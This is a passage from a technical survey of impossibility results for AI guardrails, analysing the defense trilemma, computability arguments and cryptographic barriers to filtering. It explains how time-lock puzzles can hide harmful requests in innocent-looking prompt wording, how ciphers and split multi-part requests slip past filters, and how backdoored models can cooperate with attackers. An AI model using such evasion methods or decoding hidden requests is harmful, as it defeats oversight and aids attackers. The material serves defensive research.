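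In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give a simpler construction with strings of bits. Start with any rule that is hard to learn from examples, and change the task as follows:

- Repeat each bit of the input 2k + 1 times.
- Add one more bit at the end that gives away the correct label.

An ordinary learner can now classify every example correctly by reading the last bit. An attacker who may flip k bits will flip that one, so a robust learner has to ignore it and learn the original hard rule. A robust classifier exists. It takes a majority vote within each group of copies, which k flips can't overturn, and then applies the rule. But finding this classifier is as hard as learning the rule.

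Training data can also lack the information needed to learn a robust rule. Suppose the label equals either the first or the second bit, and these two bits match in all the training data. No amount of data from this source can distinguish the two rules. If an attacker flips one of the bits, the rules disagree, and the learner has to guess which is right. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to prove that if the data may follow any distribution, a learner can efficiently learn only trivial sets of rules robustly, even against an attacker who flips a single bit.

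That result requires the classifier to give the correct label for the altered string, rather than keep the original's label. It also allows the worst possible data distribution. Robust learning is easier when strings are evenly distributed and the rule has the form "these particular bits are all 1". Gourdeau and colleagues show that such rules can then be learned robustly if the number of bits an attacker can flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length, but that a modest amount of data isn't enough if it grows faster. If a rule involves 40 bits, for example, only about one random string in a trillion satisfies it. A learner will almost never see an example that reveals which bits matter, but an attacker who can flip 20 or more bits can often turn a random string into one that satisfies the rule.

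None of this invalidates a certificate for a classifier that somebody has already found. Computational hardness can even help the defender because, as Shafahi and colleagues note, adversarial examples may exist but be too hard for an attacker to compute.

### The defense trilemma

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published an impossibility theorem aimed directly at language models. It concerns programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Let X be the space of prompts, and let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to x would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if the score is above τ. The defence is a function D that turns each prompt x into a new prompt D(x). The theorem states that D can't have all three of these properties:

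- It is continuous, so that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe, so that f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that X is connected, which roughly means it is in one piece.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Since X is in one piece, the safe region can't simply end with a gap around it. There must be a point z that is not safe itself but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.
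2. Scores just below τ occur arbitrarily close to z, and z is not safe, so by continuity f(z) is exactly τ.
3. D leaves all those nearby safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too.
4. The score after the defence is therefore f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, which is not below τ.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theorem and its many extensions in the proof language Lean, so the theorem's correctness is not in doubt. They also show that each assumption is necessary. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. If D can be discontinuous, it can send every number from 0.5 upwards to 0. If D may change safe prompts, it can send every prompt to a single safe prompt. If X consists of only two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, D can send both to the safe one.

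### How much the trilemma rules out

The same example shows how little may go wrong. If D leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and replaces it with 1 − x above that, then D is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, and makes every unsafe prompt safe. The only exception is 0.5 itself, where the score stays at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if a response at the threshold would be benign.

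A small safety margin removes the exception. Let D leave x unchanged up to 0.4 and replace anything higher with 0.4, so that every output scores at most 0.4. D now alters safe prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.5, but few developers would mind this much. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the result for defences that may change the scores of safe prompts by up to some amount, here 0.1. That version guarantees only that some output still scores 0.4 or higher.

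A stronger theorem in the same paper says that a whole region of prompts remains strictly unsafe, but it needs another condition. Starting from z, the score must rise in some direction by more than

> ℓ(K + 1)

per unit of distance. K limits how much D can stretch distances between prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the moves that D makes. The condition can hold only if D moves prompts in directions where the score changes relatively slowly. If the score changes equally fast in every direction, the condition never holds.

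In their main test of this theorem, Bhatt and colleagues used a grid to map how harmful GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were, according to how indirectly a prompt asks for something and how much authority it claims. They then built a smooth defence that moves prompts at 89.5° to the direction in which harm falls fastest, which is almost sideways. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Another defence, which could jump between cells, left none unsafe when it could move each prompt by up to eight cells.

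Applying the theorem to text raises a further problem. Prompts are discrete strings, so the space of prompts isn't connected, and every function on it is continuous under any ordinary distance between strings. Bhatt and colleagues address this by extending scores measured on a finite set of prompts to a continuous function on a connected space. But then z may be one of the added points rather than a prompt anybody could type.

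They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs neither continuity nor connectedness. If D leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites every unsafe prompt as a safe one, then it must map at least two different prompts to the same one. For any unsafe prompt u, the rewrite D(u) is safe, so D leaves D(u) unchanged. D therefore maps both u and D(u) to D(u).

Any rewriting defence that works loses information about the original prompt, and this isn't a failure. Suppose a defence replaces every harmful prompt with "Hello". As Bhatt and colleagues note, the model can then no longer tell whether the user typed "Hello" or something harmful, so any system that logs attacks has to see the prompt before the defence changes it.

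Bhatt and colleagues list the defences to which their theorems don't apply:

- safety training and changes to the model's architecture
- defences that can jump, such as blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict
- filters on the model's output, combinations of several defences, and human review
- systems that adjust their threshold
- systems with several components that may reject or redirect a prompt

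The theorem covers only defences that rewrite every input smoothly and never refuse, and few developers rely on such defences alone. It does not cover ordinary guardrails or the filter that undoes every alphabet shift.

### What carries over to composed attacks

Giving an attacker more options can never make a system more robust. If some input within distance ε breaks a classifier, that input still breaks it when the attacker may also rotate, translate or encode inputs. Any impossibility theorem for small changes therefore holds for every larger set of allowed changes that contains them.

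But many sets of composed attacks don't contain all small changes. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who can move in every direction, because the short path to another label could lie in any direction. Someone who can only adjust brightness moves along a single line through the cube, however large the adjustment. This is why the brightness certificates of Li, Rimanic and colleagues could cover much larger changes than the certified radii for arbitrary changes. Similarly, someone limited to alphabet shifts can't change one chosen letter of a prompt without changing the rest.

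Distance is therefore a poor guide to composed attacks. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, does without it and allows any rule for which inputs an attacker can turn into which others. For two equally common classes, the idea is to pair each example of one class with an example of the other, choosing the pairs so that the attacker can turn both members into the same input as often as possible. If this works for a share m of the pairs, every classifier has an error rate of at least

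> m / 2

under attack. Whichever label the classifier gives the shared input, it is wrong for one of the two originals.

Brightness changes almost never turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, so m is close to zero and this bound doesn't prevent a certificate. With letter substitution, m depends on which tables the attacker can use. If any table is allowed, "open" and "shut" can both become "wxyz", since each has four different letters. Longer texts rarely coincide in this way because they have distinctive patterns of repeated letters. Ambiguity also hinders the attacker, because the model can't recover the intended request from an input that fits two requests equally well.

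A filter also has an advantage over the classifiers this bound covers, since it only has to resist disguised harmful requests. If a harmful and a harmless request can both become "wxyz", the filter can block "wxyz" without affecting users who send the harmless request in plain words. Blocking an attack interferes with ordinary use only when the attacker can turn a harmful request into text that ordinary users also send.

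## The argument that no finite set of rules can catch every attack

The inevitability theorems rely on a measure of distance between inputs. Arguments from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, don't need one. They also don't need the defence to be continuous, as the defense trilemma does, so they might apply to any disguise an attacker chooses. The best-known recent example is a proof that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in June 2026. NIST said it shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every prompt. The proof's main theorem is essentially correct, but it is about the lengths of computer programs, and applying it to guardrails requires premises that the proof doesn't contain.

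### Rice's theorem and filters that judge meaning

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. One such property is printing the password on some input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

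The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a predictor could always determine whether any program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that applies the predictor to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists. Now take any program M and build a new one that runs M without printing anything and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could always recognise password-printing programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

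*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. Some texts contain a program, and whether the filter should allow them depends on what the program does, as with malware. The theorem implies that no filter can be right about every such text.

The argument assumes programs with unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, though they note that detecting malware is hard in practice too. They also prove a separate result about encoded responses, which covers texts of limited length. In a later version, *Position* (2024), they conclude that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a text is permissible. This is true of texts that may contain arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that detecting harmful requests in ordinary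 prose is undecidable.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out checking whether one particular model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. A model that stops after a maximum number of tokens always finishes, so a developer can run it and inspect the response. It can still be difficult to judge whether the response is harmful, especially if it contains a program.

Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that blocks all malware and no harmless code. A filter can still block all malware by blocking every text that contains code, but it will also block harmless code.

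### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, starts from Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true statements cannot be proved from them. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, uses a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

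Chaitin's version concerns a text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the text. A million copies of the letter "a" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random letters almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that prints them has to contain nearly as much information as the text.

The proof goes as follows:

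1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Let the checker be a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
3. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text. The statement is therefore true for all but finitely many prompts in Γ.
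4. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the search program outputs that x and stops.
5. This search program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, while the rest has the same length for every n. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program for n = 1,000,000 takes about 10,020.
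6. Suppose the search program did output some x. Then a program of about 10,020 bits would output x, although the checker had accepted a proof that this takes more than a million bits. This is impossible, so the search never succeeds.

For large n, the statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker accepts no proof of it for any of them.

### From program lengths to guardrails

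Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. According to NIST's announcement, every set of rules has some prompt that can get past it, and Help Net Security repeated this claim in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

The proof doesn't establish that no finite set of rules can catch every attack. A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, and that doesn't depend on the prompt's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The toy filter that blocks every text containing "window" or "windew" is a counterexample. It blocks infinitely many texts, and a program can list them, so the theorem applies. For large enough n, a given checker can't prove that any particular one of these texts has complexity greater than n, but the filter still blocks them all.

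This example also shows that the number of rules matters little, because one rule can cover infinitely many prompts. This holds even if, as Vassilev argues, a policy has far fewer guardrails than there are possible adversarial prompts.

Vassilev defines Γ as the set of prompts that the guardrail already blocks, so the proof involves only blocked prompts. Defining Γ instead as the prompts that a guardrail ought to block, whether or not it does, would require a procedure for listing exactly those prompts, because the search program has to go through Γ. A defender with such a procedure could recognise any forbidden prompt by waiting for it to appear on the list, though the wait for a harmless prompt might never end.

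The conclusion about guardrails needs three further premises:

- For some forbidden prompt x, the checker accepts no proof of "x is forbidden". Vassilev mentions a statement of this kind as an example, but the proof uses the one about program lengths.
- The guardrail lets through any prompt that it can't prove to be forbidden.
- The model then does what the prompt asks.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the policy. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out the possibilities for a gatekeeper that decides which programs an AI assistant may run:

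| Rule for the program | Can one checker confirm every violation? | Can one checker confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| It never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Its output never depends on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

If a program performs a forbidden operation, the step at which it does so proves the violation. It is harder to prove that a program leaks a secret. A program might publish a number when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1. An observer can't always tell whether the second run will publish the same number later, so any checker that reports only real violations will miss some.

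### The cost of refusing too much

No prompt can break a guardrail whose only rule is to refuse every prompt. The claim that every finite set of guardrails can be broken is therefore false unless it is limited to useful systems.

The argument fails if the system only has to be a little useful, because a system that answers 100 approved questions and refuses everything else is also secure, provided the answers are harmless. Glukhov and colleagues discuss such pre-approved lists and note that they restrict what the model can do.

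Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition. Let P be all the programs that are safe to run, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to allow. The set A of programs it actually allows must satisfy

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper must allow every safe program, then O = P and P itself has to be decidable. If it only has to allow programs of a simple, recognisable form, a suitable A may be easy to find.

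The same condition applies to prompts. A proof that every useful guardrail can be broken would have to show that no decidable set contains all the prompts users need and none of the harmful ones. Vassilev's proof does not mention the prompts users need, so it can't show this.

Vassilev's paper also contains an informal argument that bears more directly on usefulness. A historian, a student and a thief could all ask, in the same words, how people break banks' encryption. A filter that sees only the words has to treat them alike, so it must either refuse the historian or answer the thief. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem from logic, and it applies to any filter that can't find out who is asking or why.

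NIST's practical advice to keep testing and updating guardrails and to plan for failures doesn't depend on the theorem either. The success of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences is better evidence for it. NIST also quotes Vassilev as saying that nobody can claim to be robust against all adversarial prompts. That is fair for present general-purpose chatbots, partly because nobody has defined "harmful" precisely enough to prove such a claim.

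### What changes with a finite context window

Real models accept only a limited amount of text, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this situation. It uses the same statement about program lengths, and its proof has two cases.

In one case, every forbidden prompt has a program of n bits or fewer that outputs it. The statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n" is then false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker is right to reject it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that has no proof, and all the statements in this case are false.

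This case arises whenever n is large enough, because a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it. If the window holds a million tokens, the longest prompts have about 32 million bits, counting four characters per token (Vassilev's figure) and eight bits per character. Every prompt therefore has a program at most slightly longer than that. For any larger n, the statement is false for every prompt, so the proof can't simply let n grow as it does when there are infinitely many prompts.

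In the other case, some forbidden prompt has no program of n bits or fewer. The argument can then work when n is between the length of the search program and the size of the window. In the example with a search program of about 10,020 bits, n = 1,000,000 would work, as long as there are more forbidden prompts than programs of that length.

Even this argument works only for checkers that are small compared with the window. Only finitely many statements of this form are true of a finite set of prompts, so a huge checker could contain a list of them all. The search program would have to include that list, which would make it longer than n, so there would be no contradiction. For a finite window, it is therefore false that *every* checker misses some true statement of this form, although nobody could build the checker that serves as the counterexample.

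A finite context window also means that every prompt could in principle be tested. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the number of possible prompts has about five million digits, so Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all.

A proof doesn't have to list every prompt. The proofs for the toy filter and the filter that undoes alphabet shifts don't, but both rely on a known structure in the attacks, which is missing when the attacker can send any text.

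### When a verifier misses safe cases

Vassilev's proof doesn't seem to have drawn a published rebuttal so far. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits it as an inspiration and states more carefully what a verifier can't prove. Hasan considers records of single decisions, each containing an input, the system's output and a policy. For a self-driving car, the policy might be a minimum stopping distance. Let P(x) mean that the output in record x complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x. For any fixed, sound proof system, there is a threshold for n above which the system can't prove any statement of the form

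> P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof uses the same kind of search program, but this one needs no list of compliant records because it searches for proofs that a record is both compliant and complex. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths m, compliant records make up at least some fixed share of all m-bit strings. Some compliant records must then have high complexity, because there are too few short programs to output them all.

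Hasan's corollary drops K(x) > n from the statement to be proved and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because a system that can't prove "A and B" may still be able to prove A. Suppose the policy requires a car to stop at least two metres from an obstacle, and each record contains the measured distance. A simple program can check the distance in every record, however much random detail the record also contains. It doesn't have to prove that the record is complex, which may be impossible.

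A fixed verifier does miss compliant cases when the policy covers everything a program might ever do. Pérez-Acle proves this by constructing a program with the following instructions:

> Search for a proof that the checker accepts as showing that this program is safe. If you find one, perform the forbidden operation.

If the checker accepted such a proof, the program would perform the forbidden operation and the checker would be wrong. A sound checker therefore never accepts one, and the program searches forever. The program is safe, but the checker can't certify it. The program is longer than the checker by only a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four small checkers, each 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker certified the program built against it, and none of the programs performed the operation in 100,000 steps.

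Here the checker fails to certify some safe programs. If the gatekeeper blocks everything without a certificate, this failure lets no attack through, but some people have their safe programs refused. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which checks extension programs before they run in the core of an operating system and admits only those it can prove safe. The same tradeoff applies to the neural-network verifiers that sometimes return "unknown".

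If the checker is sound, the argument above proves that the program it misses is safe, and one could add that argument to the checker. The extended checker would then miss some other safe program. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev describes a similar cycle, in which adding statements to a theory always leaves new gaps. If a gatekeeper blocks by default, each new gap makes it refuse another safe program rather than let another attack through.

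A property that is undecidable in general can still be provable for particular programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody can certify the program yet because the conjecture is unproved, but a proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that such limits apply to guarantees across all inputs and don't make every individual case unsolvable.

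### Finite systems can still be too expensive to check

Whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps is decidable, because one can run it for T steps and see. But the check may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts before time runs out.

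Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program designed to defeat it. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right. Random programs were much easier to check. About 1.6% of 2.2 million were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But an attacker can choose the rare programs that take longer.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) ask whether an AI agent, a language model that can run programs as tools, will ever run a program from a dangerous set. No algorithm can answer this in every case if the agent's context, the values it handles or the running time of its tools is unlimited. If all three are limited and a computer can check which programs are dangerous, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so every known general method can take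 exponentially long.

The cost is easy to see for a tester who can only observe what the agent would do in a given context. Suppose the context holds ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9. Franco and Gershenson's formula gives

> 10¹⁰ + 9

observations in the worst case. With fewer, the tester could miss the one context in which the agent runs a dangerous program. Reading the agent's code can help with particular agents, but no known method avoids the exponential cost for all of them.

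*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also extends the argument to finite systems. An exhaustive search can determine whether a safety property holds for a single finite system, though it may take far too long, but certifying a property for all finite systems is undecidable. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

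Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs this broader guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which system it will become. That makes it very hard to cover all its future versions with a single certificate. But a developer certifying one fixed model behind one fixed guardrail needs a proof only for that system, and can refuse any update that lacks a new proof.

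## Content that a filter cannot read or sees only in pieces

Certifying one fixed model with a limited context window avoids undecidability, but a filter in front of that model can still fail because it lacks the computing power to uncover what a prompt contains, or because it sees only one part of what an attacker is collecting.

### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read after a set amount of computation, but not much sooner. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

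> r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n, r and t has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help. The creator has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, they can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n, and t can be in the billions.

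Cryptographers assume from decades of experience that the solver can't find a faster way, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer could find p and q, though newer puzzles rely on problems that quantum computers may not be able to solve.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used these puzzles to prove a theorem about filters that screen prompts. It starts with a source G of innocent prompts, which the filter has to accept. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers think, there is a model M′ and a second source of prompts G′ such that:

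- prompts from G′ get M′ to respond harmfully
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G, except with a small advantage over guessing

The attack behind the theorem has three steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request form a string of bits that looks random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve the puzzle.
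2. The attacker generates a prompt with G, but uses these bits wherever G would make a random choice.
3. M′ works out from the prompt which choices G made, and so recovers the bits. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

For instance, if G picks one of four equally likely opening words, the choice carries two bits. Unequal probabilities are harder. When a word has probability 3/4, three of the four possible pairs of bits lead to it, so the word alone doesn't reveal which pair the attacker used. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover uncertainty to the next word. The finished prompt reads like any other prompt from G.

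### What the theorem assumes

The theorem proves that some model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues design M′ with G built in and make it search every prompt for a puzzle and follow whatever it finds there. They call this behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". They argue that a filter built without access to a model's internals must work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a fair argument against an outside auditor who promises a filter for any model, but it doesn't show that a developer's own model has such a hidden mode.

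The fully proved version also requires the hidden request to be very short, and M′ must recognise it from a stored list of harmful prompts. That proof covers only the 1996 puzzle.

The innocent prompts must contain enough randomness to hold the puzzle and the encrypted request. A service that accepts only 1,000 fixed questions allows about ten bits of choice, which is far too little, but a general chatbot allows plenty because it has to accept long messages on any subject.

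The theorem applies only to filters that are much faster than the model M′. If M′ takes about t steps per token, the filter's running time must stay well below t^ε, for some unspecified ε less than 1. If ε were 0.5 and M′ took a trillion steps per token, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes half as many steps as M′.

In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that developers do use filters much smaller than their models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters (adjustable constants). But size is a poor guide to whether a filter can solve a time-lock puzzle that the model can, because the puzzle requires consecutive steps and large models do much of their extra arithmetic in parallel. The difference in consecutive steps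 is greatest when the model reasons at length or runs code before answering and the filter gives an immediate verdict.

The later version also reports a test of two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% when each letter was shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. For Google's ShieldGemma, the figures were 79% and 92%. Undoing a shift takes at most 26 attempts, so both filters had enough computing power but didn't decode the text. The experiment is evidence that these filters were weak, but it doesn't test the barrier in the theorem.

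If the attacker and the model share a key, slower filters fail too:

| What the attacker has | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles are hard |
| The model's public key | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption is secure |
| A secret key shared with the model | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |

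"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both results about keys hold only if the model cooperates with attackers, for instance because someone tampered with its training.

### Filters that read the response

If a hidden request gets past the prompt filter, M′ answers it in plain text, so a second filter could still block the response. Ball and colleagues also prove that for any harmless model M, there is a model M′ and a measure of harm such that M′ gives harmful responses that no efficient filter can tell apart from M's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

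The proof hides a puzzle in the wording of the response and defines the response as harmful because of what the puzzle contains. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and shows that it constructs the model and the measure of harm together. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a filter for a measure of harm fixed in advance.

The puzzle in this proof also takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, so no real reader could extract its contents. A reader with enough time could solve a shorter puzzle, but so could a filter given the same amount of time.

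Ball and colleagues note that a response filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on one such filter, which searched each response for known secret strings and let none through in 15,000 attacks. If "harm" means that the exact string appears, this filter can be certified correct for every possible prompt, but it would miss the same secret written backwards.

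### Responses the reader can decode

That weakness is the subject of an impossibility theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, which needs no assumptions about cryptography. It has three premises:

- A text is forbidden if its reader can turn it back into a forbidden text.
- The model can apply any invertible transformation to its response when the user asks.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the reader can undo.

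The filter must forbid either every text or none. If x is a forbidden text and y is any other text, there is an invertible transformation that swaps x and y and leaves everything else unchanged. A reader who knows this transformation can recover x from y. The filter can't rule out such a reader, so it must forbid y too.

The swap in the proof doesn't help an attacker, however, because anyone who can write down a table that swaps x and y already has x. To learn something new, the attacker needs a transformation that doesn't require knowing the response in advance, such as a standard cipher. Ciphers usually produce gibberish, which a filter can refuse. The method of Ball and colleagues is more worrying because it disguises encrypted text as ordinary prose.

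Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem covers only filters that judge the response without seeing the prompt. A filter that sees both might find the encoding instructions in the prompt.

A model may also be unable to write well-disguised encrypted text. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) studied generators that write one token at a time and carry very little information from one token to the next beyond what appears in the text. They proved that such generators can't faithfully produce pseudorandom strings or hide public-key messages in ordinary-looking text.

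The response theorem of Ball and colleagues probably needs a model with more private memory than this, because M′ has to store a whole puzzle while it writes. A hidden scratchpad or access to a code interpreter could provide that memory. The limit also doesn't apply to keys the model and the reader shared beforehand.

### What a defender can change

The simplest reply is to refuse whatever the filter can't read. This removes the premise that unreadable text gets through, but it makes the system less useful to people who work with compressed files, encrypted data or languages the filter handles badly. Refusing unreadable text also doesn't stop prompts from G′, which are readable. To stop those, the filter would have to refuse innocent prompts from G as well.

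The strictest filter accepts only requests on a pre-approved list. Glukhov and colleagues make such lists more flexible by leaving blanks for names, dates and subjects, for example in requests to an email assistant. A developer can check every request on the list, but not everything that someone might write in a blank.

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, the premise about speed no longer holds, because the filter can solve any puzzle that the model can. But checking a prompt could take as much computation as answering it and double the user's wait. The filter would also need information about how the model finds puzzles in prompts. An easier way to use the extra computing power is to run the model on the prompt and inspect the response before releasing it.

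Ball and colleagues ask who would ensure that such a powerful filter is safe, and why anyone would still need the original model. If the attacker and the model share a key, extra computing power does not help the filter.

A monitor could instead read the model's internal states, the numbers it calculates while producing a response. M′ has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so those numbers must contain the request in some form. The premise that the filter works from outside the model then no longer holds. Users lose little apart from the occasional false alarm, but an outside auditor needs access to the model's internals, which Ball and colleagues recommend.

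Such access doesn't guarantee that the monitor will understand what it reads. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker who makes a function misbehave on a secret trigger, and a defender who must spot the trigger when it arrives. The paper proves that no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs, exists. An efficient defence does exist for decision trees, which are much simpler. Trained language models may be easier to monitor than the worst case, but nobody has proved this.

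The developer could also limit which encodings the model will process. The premise that the model decodes whatever it receives would then no longer hold, but programmers and others who need help with encoded data would lose some of that help. If the limit comes from training, the evidence that it works is test results. A program that rewrites every prompt before the model reads it is more reliable, because rewording destroys the bits encoded in the original wording.

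Ball and colleagues prove a limit on this defence as well. A watermark is a hidden signal in the choice of words that lets a developer recognise a model's text. If some watermark survives a given kind of edit, then for some model an attacker can use it to get harmful requests past every efficient filter that makes only such edits. No known watermark survives all rewriting, so the theorem does not cover thorough paraphrasing. But thorough paraphrasing makes the model worse at proofreading, programming and any other task that depends on the exact wording.

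### Requests in several parts

All of these defences examine one exchange at a time. Suppose a forbidden text w consists of parts that are each permitted:

> w = C(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are the parts and C is the rule for combining them. An attacker can ask for each part in a separate conversation and apply C at home. The filter never sees w or C.

A certificate for single messages can correctly prove that no message in the perturbation set ever produces a forbidden response. But the attacker doesn't need a forbidden response here, because safety depends on the whole collection of responses, which the certificate doesn't cover.

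To divide a request, an attacker has to know C and which parts to ask for, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. Every text consists of permitted letters, for example, but putting them in the right order requires already knowing the text. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on the subject and on what they know beforehand.

In principle, a model can leak information through a filter that permits just two different responses, because its choice between them can carry one bit. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 responses. This is a worst case, which assumes that the model follows the encoding perfectly and the prompt filter lets every request through. But it shows that checking the content of single responses can't by itself stop information from getting out, unless the filter permits only one response.

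A filter that checks a whole conversation, or everything one account sends, can catch some requests that an attacker has split into parts. It misses parts that the attacker gets from another account or another company's model. A certificate for such a filter also has to cover many more inputs, because N possible messages make Nᵏ possible sequences of k messages.

### How leaks add up

Instead of asking whether each response is permitted, one can measure how much it helps the attacker. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, suppose that an attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question and initially gives the correct answer a probability of p₀. After seeing the responses, the attacker gives it p₁. The leak is

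> p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With base-2 logarithms, the leak is measured in bits. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, although both are ninefold increases. The second counts for less because the formula multiplies by p₁, and an attacker who gives the forbidden answer a probability of only 0.9% has gained little. With several forbidden answers, the leak is the sum over all of them. A guarantee limits the average leak for the worst choice of questions and the worst attacker in a stated class.

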